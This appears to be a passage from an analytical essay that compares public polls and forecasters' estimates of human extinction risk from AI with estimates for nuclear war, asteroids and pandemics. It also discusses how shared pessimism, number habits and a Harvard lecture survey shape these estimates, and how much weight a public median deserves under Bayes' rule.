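Rethink Priorities objects that "concerned" is ambiguous. Respondents might mean that extinction by AI is probable, that it would be terrible or that they worry about it. Its own poll of 2,444 American adults, also in April 2023, asked about likelihood and worry separately. Only 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. In daily life, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. YouGov's 44% is much higher partly because its question about AI set no time limit, so respondents could have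 been thinking of the distant future.

Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, asteroids, pandemics (8%) and AI (4%). Yet 67% of the same respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people.

In September 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 3,242 American adults which of five threats to humanity concerned them most. El Baz and Park (2023), in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, report that 37% chose nuclear war, 30% climate change, 16% a pandemic and 14% AI. That leaves about 3% for an asteroid.

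In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to end humanity in the next 100 years, whereas the polls above had respondents choose from or rate causes the pollster had named. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Climate change came first with 58%, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), cosmic events such as asteroids and solar flares (25%), natural disasters (10%) and AI (9%). Adding answers that mentioned war but not nuclear weapons raises the nuclear category to 75%, which puts it first.

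In YouGov's 2023 survey, British respondents could tick up to three causes on a list, and 17% chose AI, about twice the share in the 2024 survey. They chose climate change, pandemics and asteroids less often than the 2024 respondents did, mainly because they ticked fewer causes, while nearly everyone in 2024 filled all three spaces. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI's share was lower in 2024 either because the idea seldom occurs to people until someone mentions it, or because it occurs to them but they fear looking silly. Either explanation would make AI rank lower in open answers than people would rank it on reflection.

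The Existential Risk Observatory's open question gave a similar result in the Netherlands, where 11% named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. That figure includes answers of "robots" and "computers" but not "technology".

The most recent poll with a full list is YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 1,128 American adults chose up to three causes of extinction in August 2025. AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Far fewer people chose a zombie apocalypse (3%) or an alien invasion (2%), two options that probably attract joke answers.

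| Survey | What people did | Nuclear | Climate | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated their concern about each | 66% | 52% | 53% | 37% | 46% |
| El Baz and Park, US, September 2023 | Chose the most concerning | 37% | 30% | 16% | about 3% | 14% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose the likeliest | 42% | 2nd | 8% | 3rd | 4% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Chose up to three likeliest | 55% | 38% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
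| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Wrote down the three likeliest | 42% | 58% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Chose up to three likeliest | 55% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 16% |

AI ranks above asteroids in both surveys about concern and below them in all four about likelihood. Many people seem to worry more about AI than about asteroids without thinking it more likely to kill everyone. That could be reasonable if they expect AI to do harm short of extinction, or to do harm sooner.

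### The forecasters' order

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both put AI first among the causes of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons next, then pathogens, with asteroids near the bottom. British respondents in 2023 ranked those three hazards in the same order but put AI last. The match could be luck, since two random rankings of three items would agree one time in six. The experts also ranked pandemics differently from the public, because their median was higher for engineered pathogens than for nuclear weapons.

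If the public's only error were overestimating every risk by a similar factor, this ranking would mean that the public thinks AI is less dangerous than the forecasters do. The AI estimate would then be unusually low, which would weaken polls as evidence that people have noticed the danger.

The graduates' answers probably tie AI with nuclear weapons because they were entering percentages. When people have to choose between the two from a list, most choose nuclear war, perhaps by a narrow margin.

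80,000 Hours noticed a similar mismatch in the April 2023 poll, where AI and catastrophic pandemics, the top two problems on its own list, ranked below some other threats. Because 80,000 Hours gives extra weight to problems that few people work on, its order could differ from the public's even if they agreed about every probability.

### Asteroids and acts of God

Asteroids are a good way to test whether people rank causes by probability, because they have the best benchmark of any hazard. Ranking them above AI is defensible when a question has no time limit. At a yearly rate of one in a hundred million, the next hundred million years have about a 63% chance of at least one more impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Most of the polls in the table allow respondents to think on that scale, and those who do so and doubt that AI will kill anyone have good grounds for ranking asteroids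 higher.

The British survey of 2024 asked only about the next 100 years, and cosmic events came out well ahead of AI, by 25% to 9%. The superforecasters' median for AI is 19 times the highest benchmark for extinction by asteroid, which is 0.02% per century, so on this question the public's order contradicts that of both groups of forecasters. Some respondents may have forgotten the time limit, but that would itself suggest that they weren't weighing probabilities.

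News coverage doesn't explain the result either, since asteroids appear in the news much less than AI. But nearly every child learns that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs. When people think about causes of extinction, a past example may come to mind more easily than a hazard they know only from the news. This resembles the availability heuristic, with examples from school and films rather than newspapers.

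The "act of God" in YouGov's list is harder to interpret. Although 62% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, the third-highest share, only 42% were concerned about it. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents meant the phrase literally and, if they did, didn't know how to assess the likelihood. In insurance contracts, the phrase covers floods and earthquakes, so some respondents may have had natural disasters in mind, including asteroids.

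People who took it literally would be reporting a religious belief, so forecasts and news coverage would have little effect on their answers. A believer who expects God to end the world may also see nothing to be concerned about. That would explain why it scored 20 points higher on likelihood than on concern, whereas AI scored higher on concern.

The ranking also depends on the wording. On YouGov's 2025 list, 12% chose "a religious apocalypse", including 19% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats, which placed it below AI. In Britain in January 2022, only 5% chose it, according to YouGov (2022). The question formats differ, so these figures can't show how much of the 62% was literal belief. But a cause that can rank above or below AI depending on its label is a poor reference point for judging AI's rank.

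### Whether experience changes the order

YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016) reports that 27% of Britons chose a pandemic as one of the most likely causes of extinction. In January 2022, after nearly two years of Covid, the share was 30%, a difference YouGov puts within the margin of error. This suggests that people don't rank causes by familiarity alone. Between 2016 and 2022, support for having the government prepare for pandemics rose by 11 points to 84%.

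People had learned from Covid that pandemics happen, but most didn't conclude that one was more likely to end humanity. This is sensible, because Covid was evidence about how often pandemics occur and how a modern society copes with one, and billions of people survived it. The limit of three choices may also be part of the explanation. Larger shares of people chose climate change and nuclear war in 2022 than in 2016, which may have left some of them no room to add a pandemic.

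The invasion of Ukraine had a much larger effect. According to YouGov, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war in January 2022, and 61% did soon after Russia invaded, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. The increase could reflect either probability or familiarity, because a war involving a nuclear power makes nuclear war both likelier and more talked about. It shows only that people's rankings can change within weeks, so polls taken before and during a crisis may give different results.

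People who use AI tools more often are more worried about extinction by AI. In the April 2023 poll, 63% of those who used the tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so the users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

Some of the difference in concern between people who used AI tools and those who didn't is probably due to age. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI (60% against 30%), and younger people probably used the tools more. The age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, so younger people's greater concern about AI may not come from what they learned by using the tools.

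### The British series from 2016 to 2023

YouGov has asked Britons the same question since 2016, letting them choose up to three answers. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports the results of the poll that followed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities gives the asteroid figure from that poll.

| Cause | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion of Ukraine | 2023 |
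|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | little changed | 29% |
| Asteroid | 26% | 25% | little changed | 20% |
| AI | 5% | 7% | little changed | 17% |

AI rose ten points between 2022 and 2023 and was the only cause to gain, while nuclear war fell six. The rise is too large to be sampling error in samples of this kind, and a general increase in pessimism would not have raised AI alone. This is the best evidence in any of the polls that the public's view of AI changed separately from its view of other hazards.

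But the share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people became more afraid.

YouGov also asks whether the government should plan for each threat, and people can say yes to as many as they like. Support for planning against AI was 27% in 2016, 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 21-point rise for AI between January 2022 and 2023 compares with nine points for nuclear war, five for asteroids, three for pandemics and volcanoes, and one for climate change.

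Many of those who wanted a plan for AI may have had milder harms than extinction in mind, such as unemployment or fraud. YouGov also found that only 17% of Britons thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential when the subject came up, while 52% thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs. Even so, those who wanted a plan wanted one for AI in particular.

### After 2023

YouGov repeated the British question in January 2025. About two thirds chose nuclear war, up from 55% in 2023, according to Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for the campaign group London CND. The article doesn't give the share for AI.

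The American figure of 16% for AI in August 2025 is close to the British figure of 17% two years earlier. The question was the same, but Americans may have started higher or lower than the British, so the comparison neither supports nor rules out the idea that AI has kept climbing the list.

The rise that the Existential Risk Observatory found in America continued after 2023, but the Observatory published a trend only for AI. Its respondents list three causes each, so if every fear had grown by the same proportion, people's top three would have stayed the same and AI's share would not have risen. AI must therefore have gained on some other cause, provided that respondents gave about as many answers each time. This could be because people took AI more seriously or because they worried less about something else.

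In late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, YouGov found 36% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, ten points fewer than in April 2023. Without new ratings for nuclear weapons or pandemics, we can't tell whether people had grown calmer about AI or about extinction in general. April 2023 was also an unusual starting point because the open letter was still recent news.

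The same limit applies to 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is well below the 44% of April 2023, but the questions and samples differ too much to call it a decline. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all those polled thought extinction by AI likely but did not name AI. These voters may hold their opinion loosely or feel powerless to act on it.

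Other fears also grew in 2026. *Majority of Britons believe World War 3 likely to erupt in next decade* (McDonald, 2026) reports that 53% of Britons in a YouGov poll expected a world war within five to ten years, 12 points more than the year before. If a pollster had asked only about AI in both years and found the same rise, it would have been easy to attribute it to AI's progress, when people may have become more pessimistic in general.

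In Kekst CNC's annual survey, the *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), people in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa rate 32 risks on measures that include how much damage each would do to their own country. Autonomous robots and AI have climbed twelve places in five years, according to Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy*, a trade-press summary.

AI can rise in a ranking because fear of other risks falls. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index* (2025) found that fear of the coronavirus, disruptions to energy supply and radical Islamic terrorism had dropped significantly in most countries within a year. AI would have overtaken some of these risks even if nobody had become more afraid of it. The index also covers national security rather than extinction, so a respondent could rate AI highly because she fears drones or cyberattacks.

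## Whether fear of AI and fear of other catastrophes have one source

Rankings and trends describe whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who fear nuclear war are also the people who fear AI. If people's estimates for every hazard come from one general disposition, such as a gloomy temperament or a belief that the world will soon end, those who give a high figure for nuclear war should also give a high figure for AI. If the AI estimate has a separate source, many people should be alarmed about one hazard and calm about the other.

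### What a correlation would measure

A simple model makes this prediction more exact. Take the logarithm of each person's estimates, so that a move from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a move from 1% to 10%. Then suppose that each logarithm is the sum of a general part and a part that belongs to the hazard:

log of AI estimate = g + a

log of nuclear estimate = g + n

In a simple model, a person's estimate of the risk from AI is the sum of her general disposition and her views about AI in particular, and her estimate for nuclear war is the sum of the same disposition and her views about nuclear war in particular. If these three parts vary independently from person to person, the two estimates are correlated only because of general disposition. If the two sets of particular views also vary by the same amount, the correlation equals the share of the variance in each estimate that comes from general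 disposition. With a correlation of 0.5, that share would be half. Nuclear estimates would still predict only a quarter of the variance in AI estimates, because the predictable share is the square of the correlation.

The general part may reflect how people use numbers rather than fear. Some people write 10% when they mean "unlikely" and others write 1%, and this habit raises or lowers all of a person's answers together. Such habits probably matter a good deal, since switching from percentages to odds cut the graduates' estimates of extinction from AI and from any cause by about the same factor.

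A correlation also does not reflect anything that affects everyone equally. If every respondent's estimate for AI were exactly three times their estimate for nuclear war, the correlation would be perfect, even though something about AI had tripled every answer. A high correlation would therefore show that people who differ about AI differ for general reasons, but the public as a whole could still be responding to something specific to AI.

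### Forecasters who worry about everything

The clearest report of such a correlation comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that predictions about risk were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Those who best guessed other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source.

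The institute announced this finding without a coefficient, and it concerns experts and superforecasters who had spent months on the questions. Part of the correlation may also come from pooling the two groups. The experts' median estimates of extinction risk were 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters' were 0.38% and 0.074%. If everyone had given their group's median answers, the correlation across the whole pool would be perfect, even though everyone within each group agreed.

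The experts' estimates may also have a common source other than temperament. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, whose members read and discuss arguments about AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Someone who finds these arguments convincing may raise her estimates of all three risks for reasons she could defend separately.

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament nearly agreed about the risk from asteroids and other causes outside human control. This is evidence against general pessimism as the reason for the experts' higher estimates of other risks, since it should have raised their estimates here too. But pessimism may affect estimates only when there is little evidence to constrain them, and there is a record of past asteroid impacts.

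A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed testing the idea by giving all the participants a personality questionnaire. The commenter guessed that those most concerned about AI would score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions, because that trait may amount to a "strong global prior" that the world is dangerous. This would explain why the most and least concerned forecasters largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed about extinction. This is a plausible guess, but it again concerns people who volunteer to spend weeks debating extinction risk.

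### The graduates who wrote zero

For the public, the most direct test available of whether fears of AI and nuclear war have one source would be the correlation between the two estimates in the survey of graduates. The institute has published the graduates' individual answers, but the correlation can be calculated only for people who answered both sets of questions, and only about half of the graduates answered the nuclear ones. The institute's statement about correlation doesn't cover the graduates.

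On a logarithmic scale, the interquartile range of the graduates' answers (the range of the middle half) is much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons. At first sight, this is indirect evidence that people bring something extra to the AI question, which would mean that a varies more than n in the model.

But the standard deviation, another measure of spread, is almost the same for both hazards when answers of exactly zero are left out, so the zeros probably cause most of the difference. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst who keeps those answers must replace them with a tiny number, such as one in a quadrillion.

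When an analyst replaces zeros with one in a quadrillion, a modest rise in the number of zeros can greatly widen the range of answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people in 100 write zero for nuclear extinction, the 25th-lowest answer is 0.1% and the 75th-lowest is 10%. The middle half of the answers then spans two orders of magnitude. If 30 people write zero for AI and the 75th-lowest answer is again 10%, the 25th-lowest is a replaced zero and the middle half spans 14 orders of magnitude. The range is seven times as wide on a logarithmic scale because ten more people wrote zero, even if everyone else answered just as they did for nuclear weapons.

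If this is what happened, some graduates ruled out extinction by AI but not by nuclear war. A general disposition can't explain that difference. It suggests that the public's answers partly reflect views specific to AI, though these are disbelief among some respondents rather than a special fear of AI.

### People who expect the end of the world

Psychologists have studied one possible general disposition, belief about the end of the world, in detail. Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire on these beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people (*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, 2026). They then registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

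The questionnaire has 25 items and measures five things:

- how soon the person expects the end,
- whether humans will cause it,
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it,
- how much influence she thinks she has over it,
- whether it will turn out to be good or bad.

Nearly one participant in three expected the world to end within their lifetime, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in other American samples. But "the end of the world" covers more than extinction. In an interview that LatestLY carried in March 2026, Billet said that some people mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, and some mean the destruction of the Earth by a comet or solar flare. In the 2018 survey of Americans, only 13% put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, so many of Billet's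 participants who expected the world to end probably had in mind something that people survive.

After the questionnaire, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five categories of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical (including nuclear war), societal (including pandemics) and technological (including AI and disinformation). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included spending 10% of GDP, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

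People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These relations held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, so an anxious temperament alone doesn't explain them (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

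This is fairly good evidence that people bring the same disposition to whatever threat a researcher asks about. They already held beliefs about the end of the world before they were asked about supply chains or AI, and those beliefs predicted their answers. But the study is observational, so some deeper trait may produce both the beliefs and the ratings.

Each participant rated only one category, so the study also can't compare a person's rating of AI with the same person's rating of nuclear war. StudyFinds reports that the beliefs predicted about 15% of the variation in severity, but it gives no separate figures by category, so the relation could be strong in some categories and weak in others. The technological category also combined AI with disinformation, which a person may consider a severe problem without expecting it to kill anybody.

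If the 15% held equally in every category, and end-of-the-world beliefs were all that a person's ratings had in common, the model above would predict a correlation of about 0.15 between ratings of AI and of nuclear war, so one rating would predict only about 2% of the variance in the other. The real correlation is probably higher, since temperament and habits of answering also affect both ratings. Even so, a belief that the end is coming appears to play a modest part in how people rate a threat, and 85% of the variation in severity comes from other sources. The study can't show how much of that 85% is specific to the hazard and how much is noise.

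Beliefs about how the world will end may also affect which hazards people fear most. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself has reason to fear AI and nuclear war, which are human inventions, more than an asteroid. Someone who expects God to end the world has less reason to distinguish between them. If people apply these beliefs consistently, their AI estimates should correlate more strongly with their nuclear estimates than with their asteroid estimates. That pattern would be evidence that fears of AI and nuclear war share a source, but not that people inflate every risk.

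Age may connect these findings to the polls. StudyFinds reports that younger participants held stronger apocalyptic beliefs than older ones in every group except evangelical Protestants and Muslims. Similarly, in YouGov's April 2023 poll, young people were more concerned than older people about asteroids and alien invasion as well as AI, so at least part of their greater fear of AI seems to come from a general fear of catastrophe.

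### An audience at Harvard

If fear of AI has a source of its own, that should also show when people learn about AI. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

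Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a survey of the audience before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean of the midpoints rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median can only move in whole ranges, so its 20-point rise exaggerates the change. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

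The movement depended on what people already knew:

| Earlier acquaintance with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had not heard the arguments before. Newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected if the talk told them something new. The two decreases among experts are too few to mean much. The talk was about AI, and estimates of the risk from AI changed, which is at least what we would expect if fear of AI has its own source.

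The event was a weak experiment, though. Kestin and Soares surveyed no comparison audience, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room where a speaker has just argued for a high figure. They acknowledge that respondents may have felt social pressure even though the poll was anonymous. Soares was the speaker, wrote the book under discussion and reported the results. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The second survey came right after the event, so the change may not have lasted.

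The audience was also self-selected. People who attend an evening lecture with that title already think the subject matters, and 93% of this audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate before the lecture was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey to the question that Kestin and Soares adapted. The Harvard figures therefore don't show how high the public thinks the risk is.

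Before the lecture, newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates, which fits a general disposition better. Differences in knowledge of the arguments had evidently done little to shape these initial estimates, although the groups may have been alike because everyone in them was interested enough to attend. The survey asked about no other hazard, so the hour of talk about extinction might have raised estimates for nuclear war as well.

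### A lesson in arithmetic

People's estimates of extinction risk can also change without their hearing anything about AI. In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues randomly assigned 568 Americans to a training of 10 to 15 minutes or to no training. The training taught participants to calculate expected value by multiplying the chance of an event by the size of its consequences, using examples such as a volcano that threatens thousands of people. Both groups then estimated the chance of human extinction this century. The median estimate was 12% without the training and 5% with it, and the means were 24.1% and 15.2%.

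The question covered all causes together and named nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples. A short lesson in how to think about rare events lowered people's mean estimate by about nine percentage points. The Harvard audience's estimate rose by somewhat less after an hour of argument about AI, but the comparison is loose because the people, questions and scales all differ. Random assignment makes the lesson's result more reliable, although the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension check. If that removed careless respondents mainly from the group that took the lesson, their removal may explain part of the gap.

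The result suggests that a good part of any extinction estimate, whether for AI or another hazard, depends on how a person handles probabilities when answering. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask about single causes, and they recommend comparing general questions with questions about one cause.

An experiment could test both kinds of influence. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear a warning about AI, a warning about nuclear war or a talk on something harmless, then ask everyone to estimate the risk from both AI and nuclear war. If the AI warning raised only the AI estimate, people would be responding to what they had heard about AI. If it raised both estimates equally, it would have increased their general sense of danger. The results might well differ if the warnings came as films, news reports or statements signed by experts.

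### How much is shared

No figure is available for how much of the public's AI estimate reflects a source shared with other hazards. Calculating one would require the same people's probabilities for AI and for other hazards, in one format. The closest studies of the public each lack some of this data. Billet and colleagues measured a disposition and severity ratings, not probabilities, with one category per person. The Harvard survey collected repeated estimates, but for only one hazard.

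Even a published correlation would need careful interpretation, because people's answers about extinction are unstable and random noise moves correlations towards zero. If people answered the same questions twice and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.6, then the highest correlation to expect between AI and nuclear war would also be about 0.6, even if both estimates had exactly the same source. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then mean that about 83% of the stable differences between people were shared (0.5 ÷ 0.6), rather than 50%. The huge gap between the medians of Greenberg's identically worded 2017 surveys suggests that the noise could be large.

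The evidence partly supports the premise that people estimate all these risks in the same way. People's dispositions and the way they use numbers do seem to affect their estimates for every hazard. But among the British, AI rose as a feared cause of extinction while the other causes did not, and frequent users of AI tools differ from other people in their views on AI but not on nuclear weapons. A shared source alone would not explain either result. These AI-specific differences could still come from headlines or from a small, vocal group of researchers, so they don't establish that the public has judged the danger well.

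*The End of the World*, a project at the Oregon Research Institute, may supply some of the missing data. It examines how the public perceives human extinction and the catastrophes that might lead to it, including supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war, bioweapons and AI. The US National Science Foundation is funding it from May 2025 to April 2028. The investigators plan nationally representative surveys, focus groups and experiments with risk messages, and they intend to relate people's perceptions to cognitive, emotional, social and cultural traits. The institute lists the project as active but has posted no findings. If the investigators ask each survey respondent about several hazards on one scale, the results would allow the first direct estimate of how strongly fear of AI correlates with fear of other catastrophes in the general public.

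## How far a public figure should move an estimate of AI risk

The likelihood ratio measures how far a survey figure should change a reader's existing estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here the observation is that the public's median estimate is 2%, and the two hypotheses can be that the risk by 2100 is 0.1% and that it is 10%. The risk means the probability a fully informed judge would give.

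Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a person's new odds between two hypotheses are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, and finds the two equally plausible, starts with odds of 1 to 1 and an overall estimate of 5.05%, the average of the two. If a 2% median is four times as probable when the risk is 0.1% as when it is 10%, her odds become 4 to 1 for the lower risk, and her overall estimate falls to about 2.1%.

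### If the public would say 2% either way

The strongest version of the argument for discounting the AI figure is that people would have been equally likely to answer about 2% whichever hypothesis was true. Suppose a survey had a 60% chance of producing a median near 2% if the risk were 0.1%, and the same chance if it were 10%. The ratio of these chances is 1, so the result changes nobody's odds. The ratio would also be 1 if both chances were 5%, so it doesn't matter how predictable the 2% answer was.

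For the ratio to differ from 1, a world with dangerous AI must differ from a world with harmless AI in some way that affects respondents' answers. It is hard to see what that difference could have been in the summer of 2022. The danger depends partly on how fast AI systems improve and whether their makers can control them, and specialists who had studied these questions for years disagreed. A graduate filling in a questionnaire would probably have seen much the same news in either world.

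### If the answers follow the nuclear line

The opposite assumption is that people respond to AI risk as the graduates responded to nuclear risk, along the line public = 5.1 × p^0.28. Real answers won't fall exactly on that line, so the calculation uses a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 in base-10 logarithms. About two surveys in three would then give a median within a factor of 2.5 of the predicted one. The base-10 logarithm of the observed 2% is 0.301.

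| Step | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the risk in percent | −1 | 1 |
| Predicted logarithm, 0.705 + 0.283 × the row above | 0.422 | 0.988 |
| Predicted public answer | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Distance of the observed 0.301 below the prediction | 0.121 | 0.687 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Height of the bell curve there, with its peak at 1 | 0.955 | 0.229 |

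The likelihood ratio is 0.955 ÷ 0.229, or about 4.2 to 1 in favor of the lower risk. On these assumptions, the 2% that campaigners quote as a sign of danger is mild evidence against a 10% risk, because the public would probably have given a higher number if the risk were that high.

A likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 is small. Getting two heads in a row favours the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads over the hypothesis that it is fair by the same ratio.

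### Why the 4 to 1 can't be trusted

Several other choices of line, scatter and survey are about as defensible. The table shows the ratio for some of them and the overall estimate that someone who started at 5.05% would reach.

| Line | Scatter | Public median | Likelihood ratio | New overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven nuclear questions | 0.4 | 2% | 4.2 for the lower risk | 2.0% |
| Seven nuclear questions | 0.113 | 2% | 60 million for the lower risk | 0.1% |
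| Seven nuclear questions | 0.8 | 2% | 1.4 for the lower risk | 4.2% |
| Seven nuclear questions, experts as benchmark | 0.4 | 2% | 3.7 for the lower risk | 2.2% |
| Three nuclear extinction questions | 0.4 | 2% | 1.3 for the lower risk | 4.5% |
| Seven nuclear questions | 0.4 | 15% | 5.3 for the higher risk | 8.4% |

The scatter of 0.113 is how much the seven nuclear answers vary around their line. If it were taken at face value, a single questionnaire would all but rule out a 10% risk, which is absurd. Answers to seven related questions about one hazard must lie closer to their line than an answer about a different hazard would, but the data don't show how much closer.

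The last row uses the 15% median that Rethink Priorities found in 2023. A median below 5.1% favours the lower risk, and one above it favours the higher. The American and British surveys, taken about a year apart with different questions and samples, therefore favour opposite sides. A median can move from 2% to 15% with a modest change in the number of people who answer near zero, so the choice of pollster could decide whether the public appears to support the sceptics or the worried.

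A deeper problem is that the slope of the line measures how the graduates responded to differences in wording among the seven nuclear questions. The questions named different dates, and some asked about a single explosion while others asked about the end of humanity. The graduates could see these differences and adjust their answers. The two hypotheses about AI involve a single question, worded identically, asked in a world where AI is dangerous and in a world where it isn't. A respondent who adjusts well for differences in wording may still have no way of telling which of those worlds she lives in.

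The line also relates the public's answers to superforecasters' opinions about nuclear weapons, and nobody knows how accurate those opinions are. Even if the line held for AI, a public median of 2% would mainly help predict superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, which they have already given as 0.38%.

People have also had eighty years to learn about nuclear weapons. They know what one bomb did to a city, and that no country has used one in war since 1945. This helps them see that the death of a tenth of humanity is less likely than another Hiroshima. They had no such history for AI in 2022, so the slope for AI could be much closer to zero. If it were zero, the ratio would be exactly 1, whatever the scatter.

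Forensic science has a similar problem when experts state a likelihood ratio in court. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) argues that people who receive such a ratio need validation data to interpret it, meaning results from tests whose organisers knew the right answers while the examiners did not. Fingerprint examiners can take such tests. For extinction, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", so nobody can yet check whether a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 from a survey is accurate.

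### Weak evidence and contrary evidence

If the likelihood ratio is close to 1, the public's 2% is only weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at 10% because of technical arguments should keep that estimate after learning that the public's answer is a stock response, and someone who puts it at 0.1% has no reason to change their estimate either.

By this argument, anyone who has already counted the public's figure as support should undo that change. If she raised her estimate from 1% to 2% because the public said 2%, she should go back to 1%. She shouldn't go down to 0.5%, because an uninformative figure is no reason to lower her original estimate.

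To infer a low risk from the surveys, a sceptic must also assume that the public would have given a higher number if AI were dangerous. The calculation with the nuclear line makes that assumption, which is why it favours the lower risk. But the sceptic can't also claim that people write 2% for everything, because then their answers wouldn't rise with the danger.

A sceptic also cannot divide the 2% by 27, the inflation ratio for nuclear extinction, and treat the resulting 0.07% as the risk from AI. Under compression, the ratio depends on the size of the actual risk, which is disputed for AI.

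### Testing the argument on both camps

Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience was far more worried than AI researchers. Kestin and Soares compare that audience with a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Kestin and Soares conclude that the polls show moderate to high agreement, which fairly describes public opinion.

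The 70% is evidence about the danger only if fewer people would agree in a world where AI was harmless. Many might agree even then, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and the sentence sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already take seriously. The undergraduates' 40% also shows that the result depends heavily on who answers. AI was equally dangerous to both groups, and fewer undergraduates agreed even though they were surveyed later, after another year of progress in AI.

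Kestin and Soares report likelihood ratios of their own, which readers could mistake for evidence about AI. Of the 35 people who changed their answer after the talk, 29 raised it. That result is 3,734 times more probable if each of them had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up than if rises and falls were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that the event changed people's minds. It doesn't show whether they ended up nearer the truth, because a good speaker might have persuaded nearly as many people even if his conclusion were false. The 29 in 35 chance was also taken from the data, and any other chance would give a smaller ratio.

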